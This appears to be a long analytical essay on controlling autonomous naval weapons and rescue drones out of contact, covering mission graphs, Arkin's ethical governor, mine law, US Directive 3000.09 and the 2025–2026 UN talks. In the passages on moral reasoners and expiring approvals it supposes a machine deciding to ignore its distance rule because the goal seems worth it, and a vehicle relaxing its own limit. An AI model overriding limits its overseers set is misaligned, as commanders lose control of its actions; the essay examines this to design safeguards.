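If everything goes well, the drone finds the sailor at the expected position, stays until rescuers have pulled him out, and returns. If he isn't there, task 2 fails and the drone starts searching. If the search fails too, the drone goes home.

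People can rehearse the mission without a drone. The program displays a task, someone enters whether it succeeded, failed or ran into a constraint, and the program displays what comes next. There are 3 ways to finish the mission from task 5, 7 from task 4, 11 from task 3, 19 from task 2 and 21 from launch. A team can go through all 21 in an afternoon.

Rehearsing this table would reveal two mistakes in the orders. If the drone loses sight of the sailor in the waves, task 4 fails and the drone flies home while he is still in the water. If the drone is about to get in the way of a rescue helicopter, it halts and waits for orders, possibly in the helicopter's path. The software would be working correctly in both cases.

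The helicopter problem is easy to fix by making the drone move away before it waits. Losing the sailor is harder to fix. The drone can be sent back to task 3, but this creates a loop, and the mission may never end. When designing the pirate mission, Brutzman found that some looping was necessary and that human checkpoints helped keep the mission from getting stuck. A machine out of contact has no such checkpoints, so the planner needs to decide how long it will look for a person before giving up, for example by limiting the second search to 40 minutes.

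Larger missions have too many paths to rehearse. If each of 10 tasks can end in three ways and the mission always continues to the next task, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. With 20 tasks there are about 3.5 billion, but people can still check all 60 exits, three per task, one at a time. This is enough to confirm that the program follows the graph, because the next task depends only on the current task and how it ended.

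It doesn't confirm that every path makes sense, because the graph doesn't record how the drone reached a task. A drone that reaches the sailor after a long search, almost out of fuel, gets the same orders as one that flew straight to him. The planner can add a fuel constraint if she notices the problem.

The lifeboat mission is closer to the situation of an isolated machine, since it takes place over the horizon and the link may fail. Its diagram includes the question of whether a robot low on fuel should stay with the lifeboat, perhaps by attaching itself, and act as a beacon while it has power. The navy may lose the robot if it stays, but rescuers may lose track of the lifeboat if it leaves. Somebody has to decide this before launch in case the robot can't contact its operators.

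### What a logical check can prove

The group also has a computer check the orders for logical errors. The check uses an ontology, a formal description of things such as missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and of how they relate. Under its rules, for example, a mission must start with exactly one goal. Planners can also run queries that list where each exit leads. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* describes the aim as giving commanders confidence that these systems will follow orders, including prohibitions.

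The two rules that matter most for that aim are that the vehicle must be able to detect every constraint in its orders and perform every task. But Brutzman lists both as rules that description logic, the formal system behind the ontology, can't express. An ordinary program could easily compare the orders with a list of the vehicle's abilities, but somebody would then have to check that program separately.

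A planner who forgets to specify an exit also won't necessarily get an error message, because this kind of logic treats a statement that nobody has made as unknown, not false. In their later diagrams, Brutzman and McGhee fill such gaps with default rules. If the planner hasn't defined what happens after a failure, the vehicle does what it would do after a success. If she hasn't defined an exception, the vehicle follows the mission's general exception rule or, if there isn't one, the failure exit.

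The first default makes sense for a routine report, because a drone shouldn't abandon a lifeboat just because a status message didn't get through. But it is dangerous for a safety check. If "look for boats" is a separate task in the mine hunt and the planner forgets to define its failure exit, a vehicle that can't complete the check will go on to set off the charge. For armed machines, the software should reject any orders with an undefined exit.

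Even a perfect check of this kind establishes only that the orders are well formed and don't contradict themselves. It can't detect a missing constraint, so orders with no rule about life rafts can pass. It also can't establish whether a limit is sensible, because orders to stay 10 metres from a ferry are as consistent as orders to stay a kilometre away.

### Constraints and the sensors that judge them

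Brutzman and colleagues explained in 2013 that every constraint needs a yes-or-no answer, which can come from a person, a simulation or the vehicle's own sensors. In a rehearsal, someone types "yes" to confirm that the area is free of civilians. At sea, the answer comes from a microphone that can't detect a boat with its engine off. The rehearsal shows what the vehicle will do after a "yes", but not how often the microphone will lead it to the wrong answer.

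The ontology has the same weakness. It records whether a vehicle can detect a given constraint, but not the error rate. If a vehicle is listed as able to detect vessels, the orders pass the check, but the vehicle may still miss a drifting fishing boat and set off a charge beside it without breaking its orders. The commander should therefore have the designers' test results next to each constraint when she approves the orders.

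The group prefers to keep artificial intelligence out of the top layer because inference and statistical pattern recognition are hard to predict. Brutzman accepts that machine learning can help classify noisy sensor data. Keeping AI out of the top layer makes the choice of tasks predictable, but that choice still depends on many answers from the classifier. If the classifier labels a life raft as floating debris, the top layer never receives an exception.

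Careful wording can remove some of these errors. "No vessel detected within one kilometre" remains true when the microphone is broken. One of the group's sample constraints is better because it requires the vehicle to be able to detect surface vessels up to 5,000 metres away. The planner could also require a working microphone, so that the constraint counts as unmet if the vehicle can't tell whether a vessel is nearby.

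Some moral limits depend on things no sensor on the vehicle can measure, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The planner must use a measurable substitute, such as the distance to the nearest boat, and set the acceptable distance beforehand. A distance rule treats an empty barge and a crowded ferry alike unless she writes separate rules for them and the vehicle can tell them apart.

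In 2013, the group argued that the underwater environment has relatively few moral hazards because charts show most seabed infrastructure, and trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate. That may be true of the open ocean, but it's too optimistic for a busy fishing ground. The group's other safeguard was that a vehicle would abort the mission or refer the decision to a commander if it faced a moral or legal restriction, such as when an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine reserve. A vehicle out of contact can't consult a commander, so it can only abort unless its orders already cover the situation.

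### A decoy on a hospital ship

In the hardest of the four missions, an enemy secretly attaches electronic devices to a hospital ship in harbour so that the ship appears to emit a warship's signals. The group compares two versions of the defence. In the first, a swarm of robots reacts to the signals and attacks the hospital ship. In the second, the robots classify the contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, then ask a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, and the defenders search for the intruders instead.

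The comparison is a reasonable argument for identifying a target before attacking it. But the designers wrote both outcomes into the scenario, so the comparison illustrates the method without testing it. The second version also relies on the robots being able to reach a person. If the enemy jammed the link, the robots would need orders to treat no reply as a refusal.

Under Brutzman's approach, people can authorise critical steps towards lethal force either at the time or in advance. If they authorise them in advance, nobody looks at the particular target again, so the outcome depends on the robots classifying it correctly while the enemy tries to deceive them.

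### What the group has tested

Phoenix and Aries operated at sea, but neither carried ethical constraints. By 2020, Brutzman and colleagues had run the sailor-overboard mission as an interactive simulation in two programming languages. They also proposed a four-level qualification process for robots, from lifesaving close to the ship to lethal force against a deceptive enemy.

In September 2020, Brutzman still listed field experiments and large-scale testing in realistic virtual environments as future work. The Naval Postgraduate School presents playback of simulated scenarios as the demonstration of its principles.

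There is good evidence that people can write and rehearse missions in this form, and that an underwater vehicle can carry out a branching mission at sea. There is much weaker evidence that a vehicle would detect in time that it was about to break a moral constraint. Showing this would require trials with real sensors and real boats.

### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that restricts lethal action to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow.

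In Arkin's design, the rest of the robot proposes an attack, and the governor checks it before the weapon can fire. The governor's rules include prohibitions, such as a ban on firing near a protected building, and obligations, which come from orders to attack certain targets. The robot may fire only if an obligation calls for the attack and no prohibition forbids it. The governor then looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected damage to civilians within limits.

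The governor has an advantage over the default rule for undefined failures. If nobody has ordered an attack on a certain kind of target, the governor blocks it, so a forgotten instruction leads to restraint. The governor also checks every proposed attack, whichever task the robot is performing. But it depends on the same sensors and maps, so a governor that bans attacks on hospitals can't protect a hospital that is missing from its map and that its cameras don't recognise.

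Arkin's design also includes a "responsibility advisor", which shows the operator before the mission what the robot may and may not do, and requires her to explicitly accept responsibility for the robot's use of lethal force. This makes it harder for people to claim afterwards that they didn't know the machine could kill. Still, an operator can click "accept" without understanding the robot, just as a commander can sign a technical file without understanding it.

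The two designs could work together in a mine hunt. The graph would determine when the vehicle searches, waits or returns, and a governor would make a final check before each detonation. As a backup, this check would be most useful if it used a different sensor.

### Machines that would reason morally

An artificial moral agent is a machine that would work out for itself what is right, instead of only following limits people wrote for it. Arkin's wider programme moved in this direction. In 2013, Brutzman and colleagues described it as an attempt to build machines that make moral decisions and have a counterpart to guilt, which would moderate their use of force. They also mentioned work on artificial moral reasoning at Georgia Tech, Tufts and Brown.

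In Arkin's design, guilt is a number that rises when the robot causes more harm than it should have, and the robot loses the use of its weapons as the number grows. This could stop a faulty robot from repeating a mistake when nobody can call it back. But the robot has to detect the harm first, and a vehicle on the seabed may never detect that its explosion injured a fisherman.

The best argument for machines that can reason morally is that written orders always leave something out. A planner may not think of life rafts, but a machine that understood why it should avoid fishing boats might avoid rafts too.

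In 2013 the Naval Postgraduate School group objected that such machines required technology nobody had developed. Language models can now discuss moral cases fluently, which weakens this objection. But a good written answer doesn't show that a machine would recognise a raft from sonar data or act on its own answer.

The group's objection about predictability is harder to answer. People can rehearse 21 paths through a rescue, but they can't list every situation in which a moral reasoner might draw an unexpected conclusion. It might decide, for instance, that it can ignore the distance rule because opening the channel will save so many lives. If a navy installs the same reasoner in 100 vehicles, all of them may make the same mistake.

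A machine that reasons morally also raises the question of whose values it should use. The soldiers in van Diggelen and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how much risk troops should take to protect civilians. The machine needs an answer to that too, and if developers supply it through training examples, the commander may not know what it is.

Brutzman makes the more basic objection that artificial intelligence has no capacity for rational thought or morality. That may be right, but such software could still protect people better than a fixed rule does, without understanding why they matter. Arkin has argued that if a machine makes lethal decisions more reliably than a human, not using it would be unethical. When a machine is out of contact, its software should instead be compared with the written orders, since no human is there to decide.

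A cautious design would let the moral reasoner stop an attack but never authorise one. If it mistook debris for a life raft, the mine would stay in place. If it missed a real raft, the written rules would still apply, and people would be no worse off than without the reasoner. This design would suit the mine hunt, where waiting is usually fairly safe. It would be riskier for a system defending a ship against missiles, because a mistaken veto could kill the crew.

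Choosing between such designs requires a way to measure them. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military tasks and for how ready autonomous systems are to perform them. The programme does not aim to build moral machines. For a machine out of contact, the most useful test cases would be ones that neither the planner nor the developers had thought of, so people outside both teams should write them.

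## What the law requires of planners and commanders

The orders for the mine hunt must also be lawful. Most of the law that applies to them is older than autonomous machines, and states wrote some of it for weapons that nobody could recall after release.

### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. At the Hague conference of 1907, China's delegate said that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people, many of them on fishing boats and junks. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which covers torpedoes and "automatic contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them. The last row of the table comes from a later treaty, Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and concerns mines that aircraft or artillery scatter on land.

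| Weapon | What it must do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanchored contact mine | Become harmless | At most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
| Anchored contact mine | Become harmless if it breaks loose | As soon as it does so |
| Torpedo | Become harmless if it misses | Once it has missed |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | Destroy itself, with a backup that deactivates it | At least 90% within 30 days, and all but 1 in 1,000 within 120 days |

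The 1907 rule requires a drifting mine to have some part, such as a plug that dissolves and lets water in, that makes it harmless regardless of who is nearby. The crew that lays the mine can't know who will be near it two hours later, and they don't have to predict it. States made the moral decision when they adopted the rule, and the plug needs no communication link or sensor to carry it out.

The deadlines are moral decisions too. By choosing an hour, states accepted that a drifting mine might sink a ferry within that hour. The 1996 protocol also sets error rates. Of 1,000 scattered mines, up to 100 may still be live after 30 days, but only one after 120 days. If 100 fail to destroy themselves, the backup mechanism must therefore disable 99 of them. Testers need far fewer trials if the two mechanisms fail independently, as with the two separate checks for boats.

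The 1907 convention has large gaps. It sets no maximum failure rate, and an anchored mine may stay armed for years if its cable holds. States promise only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time, and to warn shipowners of unwatched minefields when military needs permit. A mine that reacts to a ship's noise isn't a contact mine, so the convention's wording doesn't cover it. The San Remo Manual (1994), a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval experts, drops the word "contact" and forbids mines that stay dangerous after they come loose or control over them is otherwise lost.

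Neither treaty covers the mine-hunting vehicle, but its charges would endanger divers and ships in much the same way if it broke down on the seabed. Applying the one-hour rule to it would require deciding when control ends. If people lose control when the acoustic link fades, the vehicle would have to disarm its charges early in a ten-hour hunt. If orders written beforehand count as control, the hour would start only when the vehicle left its area or exceeded its time limit. The second reading is more practical, but how well it protects fishermen depends on the orders.

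### Weapons reviews and precautions in attack

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers should therefore identify any circumstances in which using the weapon would be unlawful. They could find the mine-hunting vehicle lawful in a channel closed to traffic but not in a fishing ground, and the planner would have to respect that finding.

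States carry out Article 36 reviews themselves and don't have to publish them. The article also gives no test for when a software update turns an old weapon into a new one. The *Rolling text*, the UN expert group's draft of December 2025, recommends a review of any change that significantly affects how a lethal autonomous weapons system identifies, selects or engages targets.

Article 57 turns the duties of precaution and proportionality into rules for each attack. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that spare civilians. This wording suits prior control because it places the main duties on people who act before anyone fires. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including both humanitarian and military considerations. If a navy could easily have sent a vehicle with a camera,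 it can't excuse an unverified target on the grounds that the vehicle it sent had none.

Article 57 fits the mine hunt imperfectly. The protocol's detailed rules on attacks protect civilians on land, including from attacks launched at sea. For other operations at sea, the article requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Lawyers could also dispute whether blowing up a mine is an attack, since the protocol defines attacks as violence against the adversary. The San Remo Manual partly fills the gap in the rules at sea by setting out similar precautions for naval attacks, which it assigns to those who "plan, decide upon or execute" them.

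The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not ratified the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regards the main precautions as customary law that binds every state. Some governments do not accept this for every rule. On the last day of the UN group's talks, a Turkish delegate said that Türkiye's agreement to the text did not mean it accepted the text's rules as settled customary law, according to a United Nations transcript.

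### Who can cancel an attack when the link is down

Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. Suppose the vehicle has attached a charge with a one-hour timer to a suspected mine, and a ferry with engine trouble anchors above it. The planner would call off the detonation if she could, but she doesn't know about the ferry and can't reach the vehicle.

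The article specifies who must take precautions before an attack, but not who must cancel one. The ICRC's 1987 commentary applies the duty to cancel mainly to the people carrying out the attack, such as a pilot who sees a red cross on the roof of the target. Nobody is in that position at the mine. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel. On that reading, nobody breaks the rule when the charge goes off under the ferry.

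This reading is sensible for an artillery shell, which no one can call back and which lands within a minute or so. For a machine that hunts for ten hours, it would let a navy avoid the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon it can't contact. The best reply is that choosing such a weapon is a choice of means, so the planner has to justify it under the earlier precautions. She must then plan for her inability to cancel and can't use it as an excuse.

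Lawyers also disagree about whether the attack is the whole mission or each detonation. If it is the whole mission, the commander decided on it at launch, and her legal responsibility depends on what she could have expected then. If each detonation is a separate attack, someone must have decided on each, although nobody knew which objects the vehicle would find. The first view becomes less convincing as the mission gets longer and the area larger, because it would let a commander approve a month of detonations across a whole sea as a single attack.

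A planner can respond to the cancellation problem by narrowing what the vehicle may do until the facts are unlikely to change. Suppose boats enter the danger area around a charge at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours of the last check is

1 − e^(−λt).

This stays below 5% only while λt is below about 0.051. In a fishing ground with one boat every two hours (λ = 0.5), an authorisation based on the planner's last look at the traffic is valid for only six minutes. In a closed channel with one stray boat every 200 hours (λ = 0.005), it is valid for just over ten hours, long enough for the whole hunt. The planner chooses the 5% limit, and the calculation fails if boats arrive in groups, as they might when a harbour reopens at dawn.

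A second option is to let the machine abort. The vehicle checks for boats just before it starts a fuse, so even in the busy fishing ground a two-minute fuse leaves less than a 2% chance that a boat arrives after the check. Article 57 doesn't require a human to stop the attack, so an automatic abort can satisfy it. But the law places its duties on people and states, who must make sure the abort works. The abort also works only for facts the vehicle can detect, which don't include a drifting boat with its engine off or a ceasefire signed in the sixth hour. For a vessel that hunts enemy ships, missing the ceasefire could make an otherwise lawful attack unlawful.

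The planner's remaining option is to launch the vehicle without charges or not launch it at all. The law doesn't forbid an attack merely because nobody can recall the weapon, since it permits artillery. But if the relevant facts are likely to change during the mission and the vehicle can't detect the change, the planner can't fulfil the duty to cancel the attack, and she should keep the charges on board the ship. Her decision is hardest when ships will have to cross the minefield anyway, because civilians may die whether or not she arms the vehicle.

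### The American directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has a rule for weapons that lose their communications link. It is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a Pentagon policy from 2012 that was reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

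The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation is autonomous. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft loses communications, it may still engage targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but it must not select new ones.

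In the mine hunt, suppose the vehicle first maps the channel without charges, and an analyst then picks ten contacts from the images. On a second trip with charges, the vehicle could destroy those ten even if it lost communication, but it would have to leave alone any others it found. A vehicle that chose all its own targets during a single trip would fall into the autonomous category, assuming the Pentagon treated its charges as a weapon.

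The rule for lost communications therefore prevents a weapon that needs a human to choose its targets from choosing them itself when its communications are jammed. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons from operating out of contact. It also doesn't limit how old the human's choice can be, so a target that an operator selected yesterday may qualify even if a fishing boat has since moored beside it.

Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they are fielded. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive's 2023 version also requires these weapons to finish an engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they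 can't, they must stop the engagement or ask the operator for further input, so a weapon that is out of contact must stop.

The directive doesn't apply to mines, so an intelligent naval mine that waits months for a particular sound can be fielded without a review that a drone with a ten-hour mission has to pass. Hague Convention VIII, which sets rules for naval mines, doesn't clearly cover this one either.

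The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. A law passed in December 2023 requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees about any change within 30 days.

### Vessel or weapon

Navies are building armed craft that stay at sea far longer than a torpedo. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), the ethicists Robert Sparrow and George Lucas ask whether such a craft is a vessel or a weapon. They point out that the sea threatens sailors on all sides of a war, and that naval customs such as rescuing survivors reflect this. The open sea has fewer civilians than a city, which makes it easier in some ways to distinguish combatants from civilians, but a machine may have difficulty recognising a ship that has surrendered.

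Whether a vessel with nobody aboard counts as a warship matters because, traditionally, only warships may carry out attacks at sea, and other states can't board them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. It is open to dispute whether an officer ashore can command such a vessel and whether its remote operators count as a crew. Both claims are harder to defend when nobody can communicate with the vessel for a week.

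If the craft is a weapon, it needs no crew, because the ship that launched it counts as the warship. The natural comparison is then with a mine or torpedo, and the natural rule is that the craft must become harmless when control ends. A small craft that destroys itself on impact fits the description of a weapon, but one that fires a torpedo, returns to port and goes out again looks more like a vessel.

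The Second Geneva Convention (1949) requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures after an engagement to search for the shipwrecked. Because this duty falls on the parties, it applies whether a navy calls the craft a warship or a weapon. A navy could be tempted to switch labels, claiming a warship's immunity when another state seizes the craft and calling it a weapon when survivors are in the water. Under either label, the planner has to decide whether the craft should break radio silence to report survivors, and whether another ship can reach them.

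Sparrow and Lucas also worry about freedom of navigation. Merchant crews may avoid waters where armed machines patrol, much as they avoid a suspected minefield. The 1907 convention's duty to warn shipping of unwatched minefields is a useful precedent. A navy could announce the area its machines patrol and when the patrol will end without revealing each machine's position.

### What the UN group agreed

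The UN group of experts tried to address such concerns in a common text. Its December 2025 draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of LAWS within the law. It says states "should" ensure this through several measures, which the table applies to the mine hunt.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | An order that would follow it |
| --- | --- |
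| Limit the types of targets | Destroy mines on the seabed only |
| Limit the duration | Switch off the charges after ten hours |
| Limit the area | Stay inside the marked channel |
| Limit the number of engagements | Set off at most 40 charges |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters | Never shorten the one-kilometre distance from vessels |
| Ensure timely deactivation or build in self-deactivation | Disarm any unused charge if the vehicle breaks down |

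People can set all of these limits before launch. Timely deactivation might require contact after launch, but the draft joins it to self-destruction and self-deactivation with "and/or", so a machine that nobody can contact could still comply. The fifth measure would be a problem for the vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' rescue story, because the vehicle relaxed its own limit on delay when its message failed. Unlike the treaties of 1907 and 1996, the draft contains no numbers, so a limit of ten hours and a limit of ten months would both count.

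A stricter provision forbids the use of LAWS if people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. For a system that cannot communicate, this provision probably matters more than the list of measures, because a planner can fill in every limit in the table and still be unable to predict who will be in the channel.

The group discussed whether people can exercise control in advance. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked states whether the phrase "context-appropriate" acknowledged that control could sometimes be indirect, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. Türkiye later declared that the text doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of use. It also read the fifth measure as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human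 has authorised.

Critics thought the draft was too weak. It only recommends ways to ensure such control, so Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack it. It also objected that the group had deleted a clause calling for effects that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

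The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that the draft report of July 2026 again included a requirement of that kind. But the draft no longer included a restriction on targets. The ICRC wanted LAWS to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects are military targets only because of their use, location or purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service.

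This restriction is especially useful for a machine that is out of contact. A warship will still be a warship ten hours after the machine is launched, although it may have surrendered, while information about a bus can go out of date within minutes. The mine hunt would meet the restriction if the vehicle recognised its targets correctly, because naval mines are military by nature. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it doubts that a machine can reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers.

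The text changed again in the last week, when "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". United Nations transcripts show that Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained after the group adopted its report that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

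Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support within the CCW, and China also favoured a mandate that everyone could accept. Austria called for negotiations on a protocol. ThePrint reported in March that the United States had joined Russia in opposing new binding instruments, arguing that existing law was enough.

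The states agreed on the wording but still disagreed about what it requires. Türkiye joined on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, and it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. Planners can use the text as a sensible checklist, but their legal duties still come from the older treaties and customary law.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

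The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. It gave the group of experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. A binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

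Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that the proposal failed because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which lets any one of them block it. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

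No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The ICRC pointed out that 163 states had backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. More states backed it than supported binding rules in Geneva, but the General Assembly has more members and an "instrument" need not be binding.

Reuters also reported that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a process outside the current UN framework. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took this route when, dissatisfied with Amended Protocol II, they negotiated the 1997 Ottawa treaty among willing states. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set limits on time and area without Russian or American consent. It wouldn't bind either country unless it joined, but it would give planners in member states a firmer standard than "context-appropriate."

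## Acting without contact when circumstances change

The commander approves the mine hunt based on facts that somebody has checked, such as the channel being empty. The channel may change over the next ten hours while her approval stays the same. Planners can limit how long the approval lasts and decide what the vehicle does if the link fails, but making the vehicle detect that conditions have changed is much harder.

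### How an authorisation ages

The six-minute limit for a busy fishing ground came from the formula 1 − e^(−rt), which gives the chance that somebody has arrived since the last check. Here r is the average number of arrivals per hour and t is the number of hours since that check. If we divide the t hours into n short intervals, each with a chance of rt/n that somebody arrives, the chance that nobody arrives in any of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals get shorter.

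The table shows a quieter area, with one arrival every 20 hours on average (r = 0.05).

| Hours since the last check | Chance that someone has arrived |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 12 | 45% |
| 24 | 70% |

A commander who accepts a 5% chance that circumstances have changed needs a new check after about an hour. The hour starts at the last check, which may be well before launch. If she relied on a photograph that was six hours old at launch, the chance was already 26%.

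The formula assumes that the planner knows the rate, but she might have only an estimate. If she watched the area for 60 hours and counted three arrivals, she would estimate r = 0.05 per hour. With so few arrivals, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.01 to 0.15 per hour. The 5% limit could be anywhere from 21 minutes to five hours, and a careful planner would use 21 minutes.

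The arrival rate also has to be steady. Suppose an area averages 1.2 arrivals a day, all between six and eight in the morning. A check at midnight remains valid until six, but the chance of an arrival then passes 5% within about five minutes and reaches 70% by eight. An order to finish before six would protect people better than a limit of a fixed number of hours after the check.

The formula assumes that people arrive independently of each other, so one arrival doesn't make another more likely. In war, this is the assumption most likely to fail. A ceasefire can send a whole village home on the same afternoon, and shelling can drive everyone onto the road. The mission itself may cause people to flee from explosions. Even a single family driving back into a village suggests that the road is open and others will follow.

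People also leave. If each visitor stays two hours on average, the chance that someone is present at a given moment levels off at about 10% (1 − e^(−0.05 × 2)), however old the check is. The 10% figure applies to a single explosion, while the 45% figure applies to a weapon that stays dangerous for all 12 hours, such as a mine, or to a village where people come back to stay.

Facts about the target can also go out of date. In the ICRC's example, a bus returns to civilian use before the strike. If such a change is as likely in any hour as an arrival, the two rates add up to 0.1 per hour, and the time allowed under the 5% limit falls to half an hour.

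### What the machine does when the link fails

Designers and planners choose a machine's lost-link behaviour, which is what it does when communication fails. Qubit's *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, a Hungarian article from May 2026, describes what can happen when a remotely piloted drone has no useful lost-link behaviour. Some Ukrainian operators lost their video a few hundred metres short of the target. Their drones flew on blind, then crashed or wandered until their batteries ran out.

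Each of the usual behaviours can endanger somebody.

| Behaviour | Whom it can endanger | In the mine hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | People who arrived after the last check | Crews of fishing boats, if the charges are live |
| Wait | People who need the mission finished, or whose way the machine blocks | Ships that sail before the vehicle resumes |
| Return | People who needed its help, and its own crew if an enemy follows it home | The next ship to enter the unsearched water |
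| Surface to report | Anyone who collides with it, and its own side if an enemy picks up the signal | Small boats that hit a vehicle carrying explosives |
| Become inert | People who relied on it, and anyone who later finds it | Fishermen who haul it up in a net |

Returning is usually harmless for a drone taking photographs, but in the mine hunt the safest choice depends on what ships will do next. Silence is normal for the mine-hunting vehicle, so the planner needs a more specific trigger, such as two missed replies at agreed times. Suppose the trigger occurs after five hours, when the vehicle has searched half of a channel that contains 20 mines, 10 in each half. At the setting that finds 80% of mines, it has destroyed 8.

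| Order | Mines destroyed | Mines located but still live | Mines not found | Further detonations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return at once | 8 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Finish the hunt | 16 | 0 | 4 | About 18 |
| Finish the search with the charges off | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

With the earlier risk of 1 in 500 per detonation, finishing the hunt carries a 3.5% chance of injuring someone. Returning at once avoids that risk but leaves eight more mines in unknown positions. This endangers merchant crews if their ships are going to sail through the next morning regardless, but loses little except time if the navy can keep the channel closed for another day.

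The best default here is probably for the vehicle to keep searching with its charges switched off. It would bring back the positions of eight live mines and about ten harmless objects, and ships could steer around all of them. This works only if the vehicle returns with its records, so the planner has to reserve enough battery for the trip back.

### Approvals that expire

*Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mayya and Egerstedt, 2017) proposes giving every command an expiry time. A central computer directs a group of robots and calculates how long each can keep moving without any risk of hitting another. It sends this "safe time horizon" with each command, and if communication fails, the robot follows its last command only for that long. The method worked in simulation and on a team of small wheeled robots.

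A navy could apply the same reasoning to boats. If the vehicle can establish that no vessel is within five kilometres, and no boat in the area exceeds 10 knots, none can come within one kilometre for about 13 minutes. The planner doesn't need an arrival rate for this, but she needs a reliable top speed, because a 30-knot speedboat could cover the same distance in about four minutes. The calculation also fails if the vehicle missed a boat drifting nearby with its engine off.

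Geographic limits work in a similar way. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes a design by Singletary and colleagues for a vehicle whose pilot loses the radio link. The onboard software switches to a separate mode and keeps following the pilot's last commands, changing them only as much as needed to keep the vehicle inside a geofence, a boundary stored in the software.

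An underwater vehicle can't receive satellite positioning signals, so it may have to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows as it travels. If the error is 0.5% of the distance travelled, a vehicle that moves at 3 knots for ten hours could end up about 280 metres from its estimated position. The planner should draw the boundary at least that far inside the real limit.

American policy has moved towards combining such limits. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required only a time limit on engagements. The 2023 version added area and other constraints but softened the standard of proof. Testing and training previously had to "ensure" that weapons met the requirements, and now must "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to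 update the policy again, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Planners should therefore check which version applies.

An expiry is useful only if the machine can't postpone it. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has drafted a measure against systems that change their own mission parameters, and it specifically mentions real-time machine learning.

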